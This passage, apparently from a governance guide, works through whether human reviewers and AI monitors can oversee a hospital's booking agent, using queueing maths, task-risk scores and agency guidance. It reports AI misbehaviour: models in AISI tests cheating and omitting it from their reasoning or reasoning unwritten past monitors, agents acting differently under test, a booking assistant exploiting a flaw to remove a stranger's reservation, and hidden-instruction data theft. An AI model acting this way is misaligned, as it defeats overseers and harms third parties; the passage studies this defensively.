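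2. The record has fewer than 3*N*/(*d* × *T*) clean cases, or the equivalent with some failures, and no limit outside the model keeps the worst loss tolerable.
3. The cases come from a different version of the agent, leave out a kind of case that matters, or all share a condition that could change.
4. Someone could gain by causing the failure, and the only evidence comes from ordinary use or a brief attempt to break the system.
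5. The conclusion depends on the model behaving the same way when it doesn't suspect a test, and nobody has evidence that it does.
6. The safety case needs a claim that nobody has tried to prove false.

The hospital's results might look like this:

| Harm | Tolerable in a year | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment booked at the wrong time | 4,000 in 800,000 bookings | 40 errors in 20,000 varied bookings, so at most about 2,100 a year | Bounded |
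| Urgent referral filed as routine | 5 in 50,000 | No errors in 500, so at most about 300 a year | Not bounded |
| All urgent referrals cancelled at once | None | The agent has no permission to cancel, and testers failed to get round this | Bounded while the permission stays off |
| Outsider extracts patient records | None | Two testers tried for a week without success | Not bounded |

Next to each "not bounded" entry, the director should record what is missing. For urgent referrals, the missing items are about 29,500 more clean cases, including enough handwritten letters, and a test with changed priority codes.

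## Checking whether human oversight can keep up

Nobody has bounded the rate at which the hospital's agent misfiles urgent referrals, so the group can safely use it for them only if clerks catch its errors in time. Promising "human oversight" in the project plan doesn't settle whether they can. The patient-safety director needs some figures:

- the number of actions the agent takes in a day
- the share of those actions that goes to a person
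- the minutes a proper check takes
- the number of reviewers and the hours each has for reviewing
- the share of serious errors that reviewers catch
- how long a fault takes to come to light, compared with how long it takes to do harm

### How much work the reviewers have

The load on the reviewers is the work sent to them divided by the time they have for it:

load = (actions per day × share reviewed × minutes per review) ÷ (reviewers × review minutes each has per day).

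Suppose a company runs 40 agents that each take 250 actions a day, and its staff review 5% of those 10,000 actions at three minutes each. The 500 daily reviews take 25 hours, which would occupy five people if each can manage five focused hours a day. With 400 agents, the company would need fifty people. If it can't hire them, it has to review 0.5% of actions instead of 5%, or reduce the agents' autonomy so that they take fewer actions that need checking.

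The hospital's clerks need about two minutes for a careful check, so each can do 150 in five hours. Checking all 4,000 actions would put the group of four clerks at 667% of capacity and would require 27 clerks.

The review time is easy to underestimate because people in a hurry spend less time than a proper check needs. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which also multiplies the number of outputs by the review time for each, uses the time a reviewer needs "at the required depth". If the clerks' two-minute checks turn out to be rushed and a proper check takes four minutes, they can handle 300 actions a day, not 600.

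An agent's accuracy is also a poor guide to how much of its work people must review. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. Reaching 76% reliability required people to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At 10,000 tasks a day and three minutes a review, the first system would need almost ten more reviewers than the second.

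Errors that reviewers miss create further work. *Queue & AI* (2026) counts the human time an AI system uses as the time spent reviewing its output plus the time spent on rework. Suppose a clerk takes four minutes to make a booking by hand and two to check one made by an AI agent. If 5% of the agent's bookings contain an error that the clerk misses, and each of those bookings takes 40 minutes to sort out, rework adds an average of two minutes per booking. That brings the total to four minutes, so the agent saves no time.

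The director should also calculate next year's load. Suppose the reviewers are busy half the time today. Over the next year, the number of actions doubles, each action takes 10% longer to review because the agent does more complicated work, and the group hires 10% more reviewers. The load would then reach 100% by the end of the year.

### Why queues grow before reviewers are fully busy

A reviewer at 100% load has no spare time to catch up when several requests arrive together. Suppose a reviewer returns from a meeting to find 30 minutes' worth of checks waiting. New requests keep arriving, so only the reviewer's spare time reduces the backlog. Clearing it takes an hour at 50% load, five hours at 90%, and fifty hours at 99%. At 100%, the reviewer never catches up unless requests arrive more slowly.

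Queueing theory gives the average wait. If requests arrive at random and review times vary in the way the standard model assumes, a request to a single reviewer waits on average

review time × load ÷ (1 − load).

The table applies the standard model to three-minute reviews.

| Load | Average wait, one reviewer | Average wait, five reviewers sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 minutes | 9 seconds |
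| 80% | 12 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| 90% | 27 minutes | 4.6 minutes |
| 95% | 57 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 99% | 5 hours | 59 minutes |

These waits are long-run averages, and at 99% load the working day would end before they grew that long. Sharing a queue among five reviewers shortens the wait a lot, because at least one of them is more likely to be free than a lone reviewer is, but the wait still climbs steeply as load approaches 100%. Some requests wait much longer than average. With one reviewer at 80% load, one request in ten waits more than half an hour.

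Whether a wait matters depends on the action. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, compares the average wait for a reviewer with the time in which somebody can still reverse the action. If the wait is longer, a person is formally in the loop but can't prevent the harm. *SARC* requires the system to treat an action as denied if no reviewer can respond in time. That works well for a suspicious payment, but it would cause a harmful delay for an urgent referral. The hospital would do better to pass such referrals straight to a clerk to book by hand.

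The proposed cap of 600 actions a day would put the four clerks at exactly 100% load. That would work for routine bookings that can wait until the next morning, but not for anything urgent.

If reviewers check only a sample, a fault can also continue until the sample happens to include an example of it. When they check a random share *s* of actions and catch a share *c* of the errors they look at, the number of errors up to and including the first one they catch averages

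1 ÷ (*s* × *c*).

If reviewers check 5% of actions and catch 60% of the errors in them, about 33 errors occur on average for each one caught. This holds for both common and rare errors, although rare ones take longer to accumulate. That many errors is tolerable if they are badly worded company emails, but not if they are lost cancer referrals at a hospital.

### How many agents one person can supervise

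Robotics researchers studied the same problem when they tried to have one person run several robots. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), used the term *fan-out* for the number of robots a person can handle at once. A common version of the formula is

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time.

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the person then needs to deal with it. In the company example, each agent needs three minutes of a reviewer's attention in every 24. The fan-out, or the number of agents one reviewer can oversee, is 24 ÷ 3 = 8, which matches 40 agents divided among five people.

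This is a maximum because the formula assumes that the agents take turns. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) describes two coding agents that stop at the same moment with questions for the same person, one of them asking which time zone defines a business day in a sales report. If an agent asks something it could have worked out itself, it may hold up another agent whose question only the person can answer.

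In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 missiles in a simulation to find where performance starts to fail. With 16 missiles, people performed significantly worse and lost track of the situation. The results suggested that performance declines once operators are busy more than about 70% of the time. For work that needs a quick response, a 70% limit would reduce the hospital's cap from 600 actions a day to 420. Redirecting missiles is very different from checking referrals, so the group should treat this limit as a first guess and test it.

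Slowing an agent down may help human oversight more than assigning experienced staff. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that, in studies of remote supervision, the time available to intervene is consistently among the best predictors of how well people take over, and often matters more than their experience.

Better tools may also help. People who tried *ParallelPilot* (2026), an interface for running several coding agents at once, expected to be comfortable supervising 1.44 more agents with it. But this is only their forecast, and people can misjudge how well they are supervising.

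### What reviewers miss

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed an automatic check in two. In the other two, the code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the check but broke one of the task's requirements. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

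Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the study had results. They did not fix the other 43, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the automatic check, but often these checks couldn't have exposed the defect. One billing program, for example, ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have revealed this, because the balance should have been zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not have. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it.

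Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. The longer time includes making the repair, so this doesn't prove that five more minutes of checking would have caught the remaining defects. The difference is still a good reason not to base a staffing plan on how quickly reviewers approve work.

Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no clear difference. The share fixed also ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so a hospital can't assume that the overall rate of 39% applies to its own clerks. Four of the six tasks contained a defect, which should have made participants more suspicious than a clerk whose agent is nearly always right.

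People searching for something are more likely to miss it when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for objects in images, and they missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. An obvious failure may restore people's attention only briefly. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The 1 of 11 result is weak evidence because only six people contributed to it.

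*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

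*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* notes that people agree more readily with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. This probably applies to a hospital clerk who sees a referral letter that an agent has already marked "routine". The hospital could have clerks classify each letter before seeing the agent's answer, but then they would be doing most of the agent's job.

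Hospitals dealt with approval fatigue long before AI agents, because prescribing software shows doctors so many drug-safety warnings. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Many of the warnings were irrelevant, so overriding them was often correct, but doing so also gets people used to dismissing warnings.

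*Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates what fatigue could do to an agent's approval process. Its reviewer is perfect up to a set number of reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. If fatigue starts after 25 reviews, sending all 125 test actions to the reviewer lets 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the 64% that look riskiest lets 42% through, even though some dangerous actions then get no review. The result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has fitted to real reviewers. (The reviewers who agreed only moderately about which of these actions were risky were AI personas standing in for people.)

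Reviewers may also get worse over months. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": as a system does more of the work, its operators get less practice and become less able to step in when it fails. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving some decisions for people, partly to preserve their skills. Those decisions also take up reviewers' time. Making 20 bookings by hand, at four minutes each, would use over a quarter of a clerk's five hours.

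Until recently, most institutions avoided the problem by having people step in often. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents and analysed 86 systems in production or pilot use. Among the 60 respondents who answered the question, 68% said their system took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Of the 31 who described how they evaluated their systems, 74% used human checks. The survey drew on the researchers' professional networks, and practice may have changed since it closed in October 2025. A good safety record for agents like these is weak evidence about the safety of agents that run unattended for hundreds of steps.

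Developers who supervise longer runs describe taking shortcuts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, draws on interviews with 17 developers, 12 of them at one company. Some assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Of 21 experienced users of coding agents surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), 13 worried about subtle bugs getting through review, yet 11 preferred to check in only at key milestones.

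### Whether AI monitors can supply the missing capacity

Another way to add capacity is to have a second AI system check the agent. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) reports that AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use AI monitors. A monitor could read all 4,000 of the hospital agent's daily actions without getting tired.

Suppose 4 of those 4,000 actions are harmful, and the monitor flags 90% of harmful actions and 2% of harmless ones. It would send the clerks about 84 actions a day, less than three hours' work in total. If the clerks recognise 95% of the harmful actions it flags, the hospital would stop about 86% of all harmful actions. Clerks checking 600 actions at random would stop only 14%. About 22 of every 23 flags would be false alarms, so fatigue would be a problem. But even if the clerks recognised only half of the harmful actions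 flagged, they would still stop 45% of all harmful actions.

Some evidence suggests that such monitors would find signs of failure. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failures and concluded that independent judges could have caught most of them by using evidence that the agents ignored. However, the model that annotated the logs had information that each run had failed, and nobody tested the judges on live runs. The judges would also need the power to act. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the fault.

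Reid and colleagues warn that AI judges can make the same mistakes as the systems they check. Suppose the hospital's supplier builds the agent and its monitor on one model, and that model reads a changed priority code as "routine". The monitor would then approve all 200 urgent referrals that the agent misfiled that day, whatever its average catch rate. Using a different model for the monitor should help, but that model might have learned the same mistake.

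A short conventional program would handle this fault more reliably. It could stop the agent whenever a referral contained an unfamiliar priority code, and checking more referrals would take no more of the clerks' time. It couldn't interpret handwritten letters, so the clerks should spend their time on those.

It is also hard to find out what a monitor misses. The teams in Pan and colleagues' case studies that used AI judges sent doubtful outputs to experts, and some also had experts check a random sample of outputs the judge was confident about. Such sampling is sensible but reveals little about rare errors. If the hospital's clerks checked 3,000 unflagged actions and found nothing harmful, the upper bound on the rate of harmful actions among unflagged ones would be 0.1%, or about four a day. That is as many as there were without the monitor, so the clerks couldn't tell from the sample whether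 the monitor was catching anything.

A monitor can't flag activity it doesn't receive, either. For example, the hospital might add a new tool for sending letters and forget to connect it to the monitor. Outside evaluators have tested developers' monitoring systems and found gaps.

Many monitors also read the reasoning a model writes as it works. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper endorsed by researchers including Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, called this approach promising but imperfect and warned that it might not last. OpenAI has described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor, but has also warned that this might not last. In May 2026 Taylor, an AISI researcher, gave the personal view that people could usually catch AI systems that deliberately did bad things, but that this might be much easier now than later.

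There are already signs that human oversight may not keep up. When AISI tested whether models would cheat, meaning pursue a goal by unintended or unauthorised means, every model tried to. The models often left the cheating out of their written reasoning and did not reliably admit to it when asked. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can also do more reasoning without writing it down. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's tests, it solved, with no written working, maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could manage only problems that would take about six minutes.

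This matters less when a monitor can judge an action without knowing the reason for it, as when an agent files a referral as routine after a GP marked it urgent. It matters more when the concern is that an agent is pursuing some other aim through many steps that each look harmless. An agent that recognises a test might also behave better while the hospital is evaluating the monitor.

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. The hospital should therefore assume that a monitor will catch each kind of error no more often than it did in realistic tests. Monitors can greatly increase the number of actions that get some scrutiny, but they don't directly replace the 23 clerks the group lacks.

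### A test for oversight that does not scale

The hospital can measure its catch rate by planting errors. Reid and colleagues recommend planting known errors in the approval queue and comparing what reviewers catch under their normal workload with what they catch when they have enough time. If a clerk approves a planted error, the system must cancel it automatically. If the clerks catch 59 in a row, the group can be 95% confident that they catch at least 95% of errors of that kind.

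Planting one error each working day would take about 12 weeks. Planting many at once would be quicker but would make the clerks unusually alert. Some errors should come late in the shift, when the clerks are most likely to be tired. An AI monitor can go through the same errors in minutes, so the hospital can test it on far more of them.

Reid and colleagues also recommend tracking how long requests have been waiting, how long reviewers spend on each, and how often reviewers override the agent. For example, a clerk who approves 300 requests in a row, spending four seconds on each, isn't reviewing them.

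The director should declare that oversight does not scale if a plan fails any row of the table below at either the planned volume or the volume expected in a year. A missing measurement counts as a failure.

| Measure | Failing result | Hospital at 4,000 actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| Load on reviewers | Above 100%, or above about 70% if they must respond quickly | 667% if clerks check everything, 100% if they check 600 |
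| Wait for a review | Longer than the action can safely wait | Backlog grows all day if clerks check everything |
| Planted errors caught under normal workload | Below the rate the plan assumes | Not measured |
| Errors up to the first one caught, 1 ÷ (*s* × *c*) | More than the group tolerates | About 7 misfiled urgent referrals with 600 random checks, against 5 tolerated in a year |
| Time to notice a fault and stop the agent | Longer than the fault takes to do serious harm | Not measured |

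The hospital's plan fails every row, but a smaller plan might pass. If the agent handled 400 routine bookings a day and the clerks checked each one before it took effect, their load would be 67%. The group would then have to run the planted-error test and time how long the clerks take to notice a fault and switch the agent off.

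## Choosing what the system may do in the meantime

Under the plan that might pass, the agent would handle only routine bookings, 400 a day, and a clerk would check each one. So far the group has chosen bookings mostly by instinct. It still needs a way to decide which other tasks the agent may do, and it can't rely on error rates because it has no usable rate for the tasks that worry it most.

### Scoring the tasks

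The safest tasks to leave with an agent are *low-impact tasks*, whose worst plausible failure is small, contained and reversible. (A task can fall outside the US government's category of "high-impact AI" and still not be low-impact by this definition.) The director can find them by scoring each candidate task from 1 to 3 on five questions.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How bad is the worst plausible harm? | Nuisance or small cost | Harm that care or money can put right | Death, lasting injury or a ruinous loss |
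| Can staff undo the action? | Fully | Partly, or at real cost | No |
| How far could one fault reach before someone stops it? | No more cases than staff could fix in a day | More cases, at one site | Other sites or organizations |
| How fast does harm follow? | After staff would notice | Perhaps before | Almost certainly before |
| What do the agent's permissions allow? | Reading what it needs, adding entries | Changing records, instructing staff | Deleting records, contacting outsiders, moving money |

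Six tasks might score as follows. The last is one that the finance department would like to add.

| Task | Harm | Undo | Reach | Speed | Permissions | In the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft an appointment letter for a clerk to send | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Agent works alone |
| Book routine appointments, 400 a day at one site | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Clerk approves each |
| Order a routine follow-up test | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Clerk approves each |
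| Copy an allergy from a letter into a patient's record | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Staff do it |
| File an urgent referral | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Staff do it |
| Pay an outside clinic's invoice | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Staff do it |

A task's highest score determines what the agent may do. Staff keep doing any task with a 3 until someone has bounded its worst outcomes or shown that reviewers catch its errors. Meanwhile, the agent can process copies of those letters, with nobody acting on its answers, so that the group keeps collecting evidence.

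An average would give a different and worse answer. Ordering a follow-up test and copying an allergy both average 1.8, but a missing allergy can kill someone. The allergy task scores 1 for undoing because the record is easy to correct, but correcting it doesn't help a patient who has already had the penicillin. The project team could also lower the task's average without making it any safer. Adding five more questions on which it scored 1 would bring the average down to 1.4.

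The scale leaves out likelihood. The six cybersecurity agencies discussed next include it, recommending that organizations classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. That works where the group has a bound on the likelihood, as it does for appointments booked at the wrong time. It has no such bound for urgent referrals, so any estimate would be a guess, and an optimistic guess would lead the group to allow the task.

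Scoring permissions one at a time can also miss a dangerous combination. The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026) quotes a warning about a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, a way to communicate externally, and exposure to untrusted content. If an agent has all three, an outsider can hide an instruction in the content that gets the agent to send the data out. The hospital's agent reads letters from outside and looks up patient records, so it has two of the three. The letter-drafting task therefore scores 1 only if the agent can't send anything.

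A score can change with the terms of the deployment. Routine bookings get a 2 for reach because a fault could spoil 400 of them in a day. Each takes 40 minutes to fix, so four clerks with five hours a day each could fix 30 a day and would need over 13 working days to fix them all. If the agent were limited to 30 bookings a day, or if someone checked a few bookings every half hour and could stop the agent, reach would fall to 1 and the clerks wouldn't have to approve each booking first. The half-hourly check would catch a fault that spoils every booking, but not one that spoils only a few.

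### The Five Eyes guidance

On 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive process is needed at all, since dropping it may be less risky than giving it to an agent.

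The agencies' reasoning resembles the hospital's first trigger, applied to a whole technology. Agent security tests can give different results after small changes in meaning or between scenarios, and capture only part of real conditions. Until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, the agencies want organizations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritize "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

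One of their scenarios concerns an agent that approves purchases and writes to suppliers. To save trouble, the organization gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. Other agents gradually come to trust its output. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool the agent uses and gains all of the agent's permissions. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert, and the logs look normal because they show a trusted agent doing its job.

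Someone who scored only the minor tool would have approved the agent as low-risk. The score has to cover everything the agent's account can do, including permissions its present task doesn't need. If the hospital's letter-drafting agent runs on an account that can also edit allergy records, the director should treat it as an agent that edits allergy records.

### Whether a blanket limit asks too much

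Taken literally, the guidance would stop nearly everything the hospital has planned. Patient records are sensitive, so the agent couldn't draft an appointment letter or book the appointment. The limit also fits poorly with some of the agencies' other hopes for AI. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six, argues in *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders can do much to realise the potential of agents in cyber defence, which is sensitive work and not low-risk.

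Many organizations have gone ahead anyway. Agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, according to the guidance. Mills (2026), in *Enterprise AI Agents Expand Despite Security Risks*, reports a projection by the research firm Gartner that 40% of business applications will include agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025. Mills also cites research by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which most organizations had already found unknown agents in their systems. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines, had more than 250,000 stars (a form of bookmark) on the code-sharing site GitHub by March 2026. Within weeks, researchers had found over 40,000 vulnerable copies exposed on the internet, according to CGTN (2026).

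None of these figures measures how many organizations break the rule. An application can include an agent that only does low-risk work, and starring a project on GitHub takes almost no effort. The exposed copies are better evidence, because each was a real installation that somebody had failed to secure. The unknown agents matter most to an institution choosing its own policy. BSI's *AI agents an extra pair of hands or just extra bother* describes growing concern about "shadow" agents, which people deploy without approval or organizational oversight. A hospital that bans agents from anything sensitive may find that its staff secretly use them for sensitive tasks that nobody has scored.

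The NCSC has since given more graded advice. On 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions, it published interim recommendations for organizations that build or run agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC wants organizations to first work out how much autonomy the system needs and what could go wrong. Higher-risk agents should then run in a *sandbox*, a sealed-off computing environment that blocks network connections unless someone has allowed them. The NCSC also wants each agent to have a named person responsible for its operation and a way to halt the agent immediately.

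The graded approach is better for an institution that can do this analysis, because it treats letters and allergies differently. The blanket limit is a good default for one that can't or hasn't. Even a fairly strict version need not greatly reduce the number of actions the agent takes for the hospital. Urgent referrals make up 50,000 of the million actions it would take in a year, so excluding them gives up 5% of the actions, though probably a larger share of the benefit.

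### What each kind of restriction protects against

| Restriction | Protects best against | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer tasks | Errors in work where mistakes are severe | Whatever the account can still do |
| Fewer permissions | Any use of the missing permission, even by an attacker | Harm through the permissions that remain |
| Approval before action | Errors that a reviewer would recognise | Hidden errors, tired reviewers |
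| Selected users | Malicious or untrained users | The agent's own mistakes, instructions hidden in documents |
| Capped volume | Damage that grows with use | A single very harmful action |
| Limited duration | Access that outlives its purpose | Harm before the end date |

Restricting an agent's tasks achieves little unless its permissions are restricted too. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate scenarios, an organization uses an agent only to install software updates but gives it write access to the whole file system. When a malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs, the agent does both. The insider isn't in the IT group that should control such work, so limiting who may use the agent would have helped only if the system checked who was asking.

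Limiting who can use the system works better when the main danger is what people might do with it. For this reason, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to selected organizations. This approach would help the hospital less, because its clerks aren't trying to misfile anything.

Permissions can be narrower than most organizations make them. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) recommends tying them to the current task instead of to the agent, so the agent needs explicit authorization for anything further. The hospital's agent could have access to one patient's record while it drafts that patient's letter, and lose that access when the draft is done. A sandbox may need to limit both the files an agent can change and the networks it can reach. According to the Consensus, Anthropic argues for both limits in its work on its coding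 agent, because a compromised agent with unrestricted access to one could use it to get around the limit on the other.

A daily cap and an end date together set the total number of actions the agent can take. At 400 actions a day for 60 working days, that total is 24,000. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 actions, or about ten times a year at full volume, has a 21% chance of occurring in that period. But a failure that occurs once in 10,000 actions has a 91% chance of occurring even in this smaller deployment. Since the group doesn't know which rate applies, it can't rely on the cap alone and also has to remove the permissions that would make one failure a disaster.

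Some actions can be made easier to undo. Google Cloud has called for "undo stacks", which bundle an agent's actions so that staff can reverse them as a unit. For letters, the hospital has a simpler option, which is to have the system hold each day's letters until the next morning so that staff have a night to find a mistake.

### Confirmation, supervision and refusal

Several companies combine these restrictions in one product. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) describes three levels of control in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser. Operator asked the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, required the user's active supervision in a "watch mode" on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk operations.

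The middle level, active supervision, is the hardest to use at scale. Someone booking a holiday can reasonably watch an agent read their email for five minutes, but a hospital that assigned one clerk to watch each agent would save no time. The hospital could use active supervision for short periods, such as the first morning after an update, but would otherwise mostly have to choose between confirmation and refusal.

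Confirmation works better when the reviewer can change a proposed action as well as approve or reject it. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can return control to a person, who can edit the action's details or add missing context before it goes ahead. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets reviewers approve, edit or reject each use of a tool. At the hospital, a clerk who sees the right appointment at the wrong site could correct the site instead of rejecting the booking and starting again.

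The designer still has to decide which actions need confirmation. IMDA's framework names four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits the user has set. A task score can't capture the third, because it depends on what the agent is doing that day. An agent that routinely books single appointments would trigger it by booking forty for the same patient. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when an action needs approval.

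Anthropic's measurements of its agents in use suggest that experienced users more often approve actions automatically instead of confirming each one, but also interrupt the agent more often, according to Bengio and colleagues. That may be a sensible way to supervise a coding agent, because the user can usually see the code and change it back. But it would work poorly for payments, because the money could be gone before the user interrupts.

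A model's refusals also offer less protection than they appear to. The NCSC warns organizations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model or agent framework, since someone might bypass them. A hospital that doesn't want its agent to pay invoices should not give it access to the payment system, even if the model would refuse to pay them.

### How restrictions fail

On 10 August 2026, the Australian broadcaster ABC News reported that a man had asked an AI assistant to book him into a sold-out fitness class. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes how the assistant exploited a weakness in the booking software to reserve places for him months further ahead than the gym normally allowed. When he then wanted a higher place on a waiting list, the assistant discovered that users could cancel each other's reservations, and it removed a stranger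 from the list.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) said the user hadn't explicitly approved this and the agent couldn't reverse it. The agency called the behaviour *specification gaming*, meaning achieving an objective in a way that conflicts with what the user intended. It repeated its advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks and recommended human review, particularly where an agent deals with outside services or other users.

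Even a task that sounds as low-risk as booking a gym class can harm someone else. The agent apparently needed no special access, because the booking system failed to keep one customer from changing another's reservation. Removing permissions therefore protects people only if the other system enforces the limit. A score based on the user's own losses would also have missed the harm, which fell on a stranger. If a clerk asks the hospital's agent to get a patient seen sooner, the quickest way might be to move another patient. Before the agent gets its account, a tester should log in with the same permissions and try to move another patient.

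Even a well-chosen restriction can loosen over time. *Scope creep* often begins with overly broad permissions, such as a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings or an email assistant that can write to any inbox. It continues when people add access for a good reason and forget to remove it. Suppose the hospital's IT department lets the agent cancel appointments for one weekend to clear a backlog. If nobody removes that permission on Monday, the written safety case will be wrong, because it depends on the agent being unable to cancel appointments. Credentials that expire at the end of the job would prevent this. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend checking authorization at every request, because an agent may otherwise keep acting after someone has withdrawn its permission. Limits on volume can loosen too. If managers raised the cap of 600 actions by 10%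 a month, it would be almost 1,900 after a year.

Small harms accumulate even when every action stays within its limit. The group decided to tolerate 4,000 wrongly booked appointments a year. No single one matters much, but at 40 minutes each they would take about 2,670 hours to sort out, which is more time than two clerks have for checking in a year. Similarly, an agent that may refund up to $500 without approval can pay out $50,000 in a hundred refunds. Limits should therefore apply to totals per day, per patient and per account, as well as to single actions.

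Splitting a deployment between sites gives less protection than it seems to if every site runs the same agent. Suppose each of six agents fails on one day in 100. If their failures were independent, all six would fail on the same day about once in a trillion days. But if the failures come from an update that every site receives overnight, all six fail together once in 100 days. Six agents capped at 100 actions each then carry much the same risk as one agent capped at 600. Updating one site before the others would reduce that risk.

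Other systems may also start to depend on an agent's output, so its mistakes can do more harm. The Five Eyes agencies describe a group of agents that hand tasks to one another. A small flaw in how they share work overloads the system, and some agents begin to produce false information, which the others accept as true. A hospital could face this risk without any such flaw. Its agent might add a one-line summary to each referral letter for the clerks' convenience, a task that scores 1 on every question. If the scheduling software is using those summaries a year later to decide who needs an early scan, a wrong summary can delay a diagnosis. The director should keep a list of every team and system that uses the agent's output, and score the task again before another one starts using it.

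## Writing the rule: triggers, burden of proof and exceptions

The director now has a finding for each harm and a score for each task, but the project team can still reopen the argument at every meeting. A written rule decides beforehand what happens when evidence is missing, so nobody has to work it out with a launch date approaching. It has to answer these questions:

- What finding, or missing finding, holds the agent back?
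- What may the agent do until that changes?
- Who has to prove what, and how strongly?
- Who decides?
- When does a decision expire?
- Who may grant a waiver, which is a recorded decision to go ahead without meeting a requirement, and for how long?
- What goes on the record, and who reads it?

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which extra safeguards become necessary. For the hospital, it might be an agent's ability to get into the payment system without help. A *risk threshold* is a limit on the harm itself, such as five misfiled urgent referrals a year.

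Koessler and colleagues gave the first full comparison of capability thresholds and risk thresholds for advanced AI in 2024. Capabilities are easier to measure, because testers can set a task and see whether the model does it. But the harm also depends on who uses the model and what safeguards surround it. A risk threshold takes these into account but requires an estimate of the risk, which is harder to produce, so Koessler and colleagues would rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. They would still have companies set the risk threshold first and use it to decide which capabilities are too dangerous.

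The hospital could apply this to the theft of patient records. Suppose it will accept a 1% chance per year that an outsider extracts them, and expects 20 serious attempts a year. Each attempt can then have at most about a 1 in 2,000 chance of success. To pass, the system would have to withstand about 6,000 realistic test attacks without a failure, assuming the attacks are independent. If outsiders make 200 attempts a year instead, the target rises to 60,000. The target therefore depends on a guess about how many attempts outsiders will make.

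One response is to leave a margin for uncertainty in the estimates. The hospital might plan for 100 attempts a year instead of 20, which raises the target to about 30,000 attacks. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) recommends thresholds with such a margin and proposes specific ones for eight kinds of risk, from weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination. It also recommends that governments, academics and civil society help set the thresholds for AI developers. The paper was written after Google reported that a Gemini model had passed its early-warning level for cyberattacks. Google alone had decided where that level was, whether the model had reached it, and what to do next.

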